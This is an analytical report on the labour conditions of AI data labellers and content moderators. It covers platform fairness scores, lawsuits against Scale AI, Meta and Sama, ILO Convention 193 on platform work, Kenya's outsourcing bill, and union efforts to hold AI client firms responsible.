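Fairwork gave Remotasks two points out of ten in 2025, one for managing the supply of work and one for reducing health and safety risks. It gave none for pay, contracts, management or representation. Among other platforms that offer data work, Prolific scored 5, Appen 3, Clickworker 1 and Amazon Mechanical Turk 0. None of the 16 platforms that Fairwork rated earned the point for collective bargaining.

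Scale called the evaluation "overly subjective in key areas". The scores do need careful interpretation, because a missing point means that Fairwork lacked evidence of good practice, which does not necessarily mean it found bad practice. Fairwork also cannot award the minimum-wage point to a platform that has not earned the point for paying on time and for all completed work. Appen missed the minimum-wage point for this reason, despite providing evidence of a minimum-wage policy. Remotasks's score therefore does not show that it pays less than the minimum wage.

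Remotasks made eleven changes between Fairwork's 2023 and 2025 reports. Each task now includes some pay for the time it takes to load and read it, and workers get 30 days' notice of changes to their contracts. Under the rules, refusing a task won't harm a worker's rating, and workers can appeal if their account is closed. These changes address several of the Kenyan complaints, at least in the written rules, but they don't help workers in a country that Remotasks has left.

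### The lawsuits and Meta's stake

In December 2024 Steve McKinney, a former contributor, sued Scale in California for treating him as self-employed. He alleged that the company advertised $25 to $40 an hour and then used an algorithm to reduce what it paid, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). He also alleged that software took screenshots of workers' computers, and that Scale cut pay when a task took longer than it had estimated.

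Californian law presumes that a worker is an employee. To rebut this, a company must prove that the worker is free of its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business of the same kind. The second condition is hard for Scale to meet because it sells labelled data. Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and a court gave the settlement preliminary approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. The settlement covers contributors who lived in California between December 2020 and February 2026. It pays nothing to people in Kenya or the Philippines. The case never reached trial, so no court decided whether labellers are employees.

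In a separate lawsuit, Outlier workers said they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological safeguards. King & Siegel describe a settlement over wages but report no outcome for this case. Another former worker, Chloe Agape, sued Scale over pay on 9 May 2025, the same day the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of the company, Gazetteer SF reported.

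A month later, Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale for roughly $14 billion. Google, reportedly the source of about a fifth of Scale's revenue, said it would cut ties, and other clients left too. In July, Scale announced that it would cut 200 full-time employees and 500 subcontractors. Those figures do not seem to include people who find tasks on Remotasks or Outlier. Losing such a large client would normally leave less work for them, but Scale told SOMO there was "no evidence linking the Meta investment to contributor earnings or opportunities". No published count of tasks confirms or refutes this. Silva argues that owning part of Scale makes it harder for Meta to disclaim responsibility for Scale's working conditions.

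### Raters in the United States

Data workers who have an employer may still go unpaid for some of their hours. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers employed by contractors in big technology companies' supply chains. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and their median week had 29 paid hours. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30% were paid for time without tasks. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours would earn $11.76 an hour once the waiting is counted.

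A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Of those whose tasks came with a time estimate, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work, which is a problem for the AI developer as well as the worker. As with UNI's survey of moderators, dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to respond to a union's survey.

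Raters who complain also risk losing the work. GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff helped improve Google's Gemini models and AI search features, dismissed workers in 2025 after they raised concerns about pay and conditions, according to media reports cited by Silva. The timing alone does not prove that the complaints were the reason. In court cases brought by other data workers, Google has denied being their employer and pointed to its contractors.

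American raters at Appen who worked on a Google project won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour with support from the Alphabet Workers Union. The following year Google ended its contract with Appen, saying that it wanted to improve efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers.

### Adapting the protocols

Several of the protocols fit task platforms badly. Some, such as those on permanent posts and safety committees, need an employer. Training for managers does little for workers who may never deal with one, and protections for migrants' visas and housing matter little to people who work from home in their own country.

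The daily limit on egregious content would be easier to apply in one respect, since a platform can record how long each task takes. But it cannot track what the same person labels on another platform. A limit could also reduce workers' earnings, because a labeller paid only by the task would stop earning after her hour of disturbing material unless the platform had milder tasks for her. Moderators told UNI that they had this problem when they opted out of the worst content.

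Other protocols could carry over with some changes:

- **Training:** platforms could pay for tests as well as training. Prolific already pays for its screening assessments.
- **Algorithmic decisions:** the right to challenge them could cover rejected tasks and closed accounts, with a person handling the appeal.
- **Living wage:** platforms could set task prices to allow for waiting time, which they can measure.
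- **Counselling:** client firms could pay for sessions for anyone who has done a certain amount of disturbing work, whichever platform they used.
- **Union access:** platforms could let unions contact workers through the website, since there is no office to visit.

Collective bargaining is legally harder. In some countries, competition law can treat self-employed people who agree on a price as a cartel.

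### Convention 193

The International Labour Organization adopted the first treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Workers' groups had prepared for the negotiations at a meeting in Nairobi the month before. Schilling and P. report in *Alone We Are Powerless; Together We Are Strong* that at the meeting the African Content Moderators Union presented a map of companies in the supply chain.

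The treaty, the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), applies to platforms that use automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work at a client's request, whether online or in person. It covers both employees and self-employed people. The text does not mention data labelling, but Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) lists labelling and content moderation among the kinds of online work the treaty covers. Remotasks seems to fit the definition easily. A rater employed by an ordinary contractor probably would not be covered unless the contractor supplied her work to a platform. After consulting unions and employers, a state may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where "special problems of a substantial nature arise".

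For self-employed labellers, the protections are uneven:

| Problem | What a ratifying state must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Low pay and unpaid waiting | Consider extending minimum-wage protection to self-employed workers | The state can consider this and decide against it |
| Rejected tasks | Ensure full and timely payment of money that is due | If the contract pays only for accepted tasks, a rejected task may leave nothing due |
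| Automated decisions | Give workers access to a written explanation of significant adverse decisions, and to a review of non-payment or account closure | Reviews need take place only "as appropriate" |
| Closed accounts | Prohibit closures on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds | Whether a platform may close an account without a good reason depends on national law |
| Disturbing material | Let workers leave a situation that they reasonably believe presents an imminent and serious danger to life or health | Whether labelling such material counts |

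On the last point, *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) argues that online workers should be able to stop viewing harmful content without the platform penalising them. De Stefano is a labour law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations. A platform might reply that the harm builds up over weeks, so no single task is an imminent danger.

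The convention's main duties concern platforms and the intermediaries that supply workers to them. If Kenya ratified it, Kenyan law would have to give a labeller access to an explanation when a platform's automated system closed her account. But the convention does not make an AI company responsible for her pay just because the company bought the data, and it does not stop a platform from leaving the country.

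No state appears to have ratified the convention by early December 2026. In September, Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* described ratification as still to come, and unions in Mauritius were lobbying their labour minister for it, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. The convention takes effect twelve months after two states have registered their ratifications, so it could not bind anyone before December 2027. The United States, where Scale has its headquarters, voted against the convention, but states that ratify it must apply it to platforms operating on their territory and to people working there. The negotiators ran out of time to finish a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance on how to apply the convention.

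## How unions try to hold AI firms to account through their contractors

Convention 193 places its main duties on platforms and intermediaries, so it does little to reach the companies that buy the data. The alliance argues that these companies should answer for the working conditions that result from the rules, tools and performance measures they set.

### Who controls the work

Contractors employ the workers, but UNI Global Union argues that technology companies largely decide the training, review policies, software and targets. A moderator in Colombia told UNI that the quality standard changed every month and that workers who missed it lost their bonuses. If the technology company sets that standard, it influences her pay even though the contractor pays her.

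Client firms reply that the contractor is the employer. Google and Meta have both argued this in court, and OpenAI made a similar argument when it told TIME that Sama managed pay, productivity and mental health provision. Amazon accepts slightly more responsibility, for choosing and checking suppliers but not for employing their staff. It told Silva that its supply chain standards apply to all suppliers and require safe working conditions.

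The firms have a point, because every buyer specifies what it wants. A supermarket that tells a bakery how thickly to slice its bread does not become the bakers' employer. UNI's argument is strongest where the client also decides how people work, for example by setting the number of videos per shift. It is weaker where the contractor's own managers decide, as may have happened when the team leader gave one worker all the sexually explicit material.

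The division of responsibility between client and contractor is less clear because the contractor has to fund pay and counselling from the price the client agrees to. Many contractors also depend on very few clients. Silva found that one client can account for between 14% and 48% of a data supplier's revenue, while Amazon appears to use 18 such suppliers, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. A client can therefore replace a supplier much more easily than the supplier can replace the client.

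### Bargaining with the contractor

UNI's main success is its 2022 global agreement with Teleperformance, a contractor with about 490,000 employees. As UNI describes it, the agreement covers union rights rather than wages. The company promises not to oppose organising, and national unions use that promise to recruit members and negotiate local contracts. Teleperformance's moderators in Colombia have won a collective agreement this way. In June 2025, moderators in Portugal and Kenya were still organising with their national unions.

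No client firm signed the global agreement, so even if Teleperformance agrees to slow the work down, a client can refuse to pay for the extra hours or buy the work elsewhere. UNI's account of the Colombian contract does not include its terms, so it is unclear whether the moderators won any limit on targets or exposure.

Teleperformance is so far an exception among the big contractors. Telus has made no such promise, and its annual report lists unionisation as a business risk. According to media reports that UNI cites, Telus dismissed moderators in Turkey when they tried to organise. In Germany, it suspended a union member who had spoken to the Bundestag, then reinstated him after his union took legal action. Concentrix, another large contractor, says that unions represent only a small number of its 450,000 employees.

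The January 2026 strike at Covalen in Dublin is a closer test for AI work, because some of the staff there train AI for Meta. The strikers demanded union recognition and better pay, leave and redundancy terms. A strike hurts the client only if the client needs the work and cannot quickly get it done elsewhere. Meta was about to cut back on outside moderators, and Covalen soon announced further possible redundancies. In that situation a union may still win better redundancy terms from the contractor, but it has little power to make the client keep the jobs.

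No published collective agreement seems to cover AI labellers specifically. The Teleperformance agreement covers labour rights at the company in general, so it presumably protects any labellers there who want to organise. No AI firm appears to have adopted the alliance's protocols. Meta responded that it audits its contractors, and OpenAI seems not to have replied publicly by early December 2026.

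### Suing the client in Kenya

The main advantage of a lawsuit over bargaining is that it can name the client firm directly. Motaung, the Facebook moderator whom Sama had fired in 2019, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and union-busting, according to Nothias in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no power over companies incorporated in the United States and Ireland. In February 2023 the judge refused to remove Meta from the case, partly because Meta offers its products in Kenya and earns advertising revenue from them.

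About 185 other moderators sued in March 2023, after Meta closed its moderation hub at Sama. They said they had lost their jobs for organising a union and that a second contractor, Majorel, had then blacklisted them (Obulutsa, Ross and Potter, 2023, *Mediation fails between Meta and Kenyan moderators, rights group says*). According to Nothias, the moderators alleged that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them.

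In this second case, a judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", in part because they reviewed posts on Meta's own software. The alliance makes a similar argument about control. The judge's reasoning could also help AI labellers, many of whom work with a client's tools and written instructions. But the judge made this finding before any trial, and a trial court could still disagree.

The moderators won several early rulings but have gained little from them so far. In June 2023 the court ordered Sama to keep paying them and Meta to provide medical and psychiatric care. The parties tried mediation under a former chief justice that August, but it had collapsed by October. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of "buying time". In December 2023 the court refused to hold Meta in contempt.

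Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that both cases against Meta could go ahead in Kenya, but it did not decide whether Meta owes the moderators anything. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2024) reproduces a news report that the 185 moderators want $1.6 billion in compensation. Nothias gives the same figure for a restitution fund in a separate case about hate speech in Ethiopia, so someone may have confused the two.

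In February 2026 the employment court postponed a further ruling in both cases, which delayed the trial again, according to Capital News' *Court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta* (2026). No trial seems to have begun by early December, four and a half years after Motaung sued. The delay harms the moderators more than Meta, because many came to Kenya from other countries and may have to leave before the court hears them if they lose their work permits.

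Former workers are still bringing claims. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports a new suit against Meta and Sama for an average of 120 million shillings per claimant. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that campaigns to hold technology companies accountable, called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It argues that the current system leaves workers to pursue the contractor while the client benefits (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

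It is unclear how much these rulings would help someone who labelled data for a company such as OpenAI. In the Ethiopian case, the High Court accepted jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed their petition. Sama stopped that work three months later, according to Gathimba's *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (2026). By the court's reasoning, an AI company that ended its Kenyan contract before anyone sued might avoid the court's jurisdiction. The reasoning in Motaung's case would be more useful to labellers, because an AI company can have paying customers in Kenya long after it stops buying data there.

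### Kenya's outsourcing bill

While the cases continued, Kenyan politicians proposed changing the law. According to *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026), President William Ruto told Sama representatives in December 2024 that his side had changed the law and that nobody would be able to take them to court again. But the bill had appeared only the month before, and its text does not give Sama that protection.

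Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024) reproduces the relevant clause, which makes an outsourcing company responsible for any claim that its employees bring under their employment contracts. The company also can't argue in its defence that someone else benefited from the work. *New Kenyan Law Targets Exploitation in Outsourcing Firms* presents the clause as protection for workers. Nation reported that digital workers who protested to senators saw it as legal immunity for technology companies.

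The protesters' fear is reasonable, but the clause makes the contractor responsible without expressly releasing the client. The bill defines an employer as a person who "has entered into a contract of service", and Motaung's lawyers have already persuaded a judge to treat Meta as a party to his contract. The bill also defines outsourcing as a transfer of activities and "decision rights" to the service provider, so a union could argue that a client that still sets the targets and review rules has kept many of those rights. Meta would presumably reply that the clause is meant to give workers one clear defendant.

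The bill's status is unclear. Otieno and colleagues write that parliament approved the changes in August 2026. Mzalendo, which tracks Kenya's parliament, records the Senate's third reading on 7 August 2025 and no presidential assent. Nation reported after the Senate's vote that the bill would go to the National Assembly. Either Otieno and colleagues gave the wrong year for the Senate's vote, or Mzalendo missed a later vote in the Assembly.

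The clause would help workers because the contractor employing them could no longer blame the client for unpaid wages. It would help much less if the contractor had run out of money.

### When the client leaves

A client that dislikes a contractor's labour costs, publicity or legal problems can end the contract. UNI says that in several cases workers who raised concerns or tried to organise faced threats that the work would be moved to another country.

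A contractor can lose much of its revenue when one client leaves. Google, which had been providing about 30% of Appen's revenue, stopped working with the company a year after Appen's raters won their 45% pay rise. Silva reports that Appen cut costs by $13.5 million and shed at least 100 direct employees. Nobody has published how many self-employed contributors lost work. The pay rise may have influenced Google's decision, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

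Sama lost its moderation work for Meta in 2023. It then concentrated on services such as AI data labelling, still partly for Meta, according to the American broadcaster WHIO. On 16 April 2026 Sama gave notice of 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that most of the affected employees worked on that contract, which Sama had tried and failed to keep.

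Union pressure is only one possible reason for Meta's second exit. Besides the lawsuits, HapaKenya (2026) points to an investigation into privacy violations involving Ray-Ban smart glasses. Kenya's data protection authority confirmed the investigation on 31 March, about two weeks before the redundancy notice. Sama's country head said only that client programmes change.

*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama told its creditors in November 2026 that it was winding down and liquidating its assets. One reading, which Sama's own explanation supports, is that legal pressure on a contractor destroys the jobs it was meant to improve. The randomised trial in Nairobi found that jobs at Sama raised people's earnings, so many former employees may struggle to find work that pays as well.

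However, Sama survived for more than four years after Motaung sued, but for less than seven months after announcing that it had lost Meta's contract. The timing suggests that losing the client mattered at least as much as the lawsuits. The lawsuits may still have contributed by costing Sama money and making Meta less willing to stay.

The other reading is that Sama's collapse shows why client firms need to be liable. A court can still rule against a company in liquidation, but the winner usually has to share the company's remaining assets with other creditors. If Kenyan law let workers sue only the contractor, Sama's former moderators could win their cases and receive very little.

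A contractor with few assets also has less reason to prevent harm. Suppose a contractor worth $5 million has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and could remove the risk by spending $2 million on counselling and a slower pace of work. The expected harm is $10 million, so the spending is worthwhile. But the contractor cannot lose more than its $5 million, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 million and it saves money by doing nothing. A large client that had to pay the full $100 million would have good reason to fund the precautions.

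That is a good argument for making clients liable, but it doesn't show that liability would save jobs in Kenya. If Kenya alone held clients responsible, they could buy the same work in India or the Philippines, whose outsourcing success the bill's supporters want to copy. Liability would work better if it applied to clients wherever they bought the work. Silva suggests that the European Union's due diligence directive could partly achieve this because it will cover the largest technology companies, although the EU has recently weakened it.

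An alliance of unions from several countries could also make moving the work less attractive, if it is strong where the work might go. The founders of the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators included a union from the Philippines but none from India.

### Other organisations of data workers

The unions in the alliance have powers that most other groups of data workers lack. In many countries, an employer must negotiate with a recognised union, and the law protects workers when the union calls a strike. Recognition usually requires an identifiable employer and enough members who are willing to be counted.

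The African Content Moderators Union seeks to represent the broadest group of workers. Its co-founder Richard Mathenge spent two years at Sama as a data annotator and team leader, and he wanted an umbrella organisation for moderators and technology workers across Africa. In *Data Workers Organizing*, Mathenge describes the conditions of both moderators and annotators as the reason for forming the union. Like the alliance, it demands living wages, but it also demands training and promotion, which matter to people who don't want to label data for their whole careers. No contractor seems to have recognised it for bargaining, and the liquidation removes the employer where many of its organisers met.

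Kenya's Data Labelers Association can admit people who have no employer, which makes it a better fit for workers on task platforms. It can advise members and lobby governments, as it did in Geneva. But most of its members keep their membership secret, so it would have trouble proving to a company how many of the company's workers it represents.

Data Workers United is different again, because outside donors pay for it. Its funder is the Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest, which belongs to the philanthropic network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife, Pam, according to *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*. That allows the network to help people who cannot yet afford union dues, but it also depends on a donor's continued interest. At the first meeting, one participant asked how to organise without an existing community of workers. A colleague from Venezuela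 advised starting by talking to others and collecting information. The network's models include the Data Labelers Association, the first strikes by moderators in Spain, and works councils at TikTok, Majorel and Telus in Germany. (A works council is a body elected by staff, with legal rights to information and consultation.)

None of these three groups appears to have a formal agreement with the alliance. There are personal links, most clearly through Sonia Kgomo, who has been active in both the African Content Moderators Union and UNI's African campaign. But the gaps between the organisations matter to people who change jobs. Okinyi, who wrote about the closure of Remotasks, had been a moderator and a labeller at Sama before he worked through the platform. The alliance's protocols clearly cover his moderation job but only partly fit his labelling job at Sama. For his work through Remotasks,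 he would probably have needed something like the Data Labelers Association, which did not yet exist.
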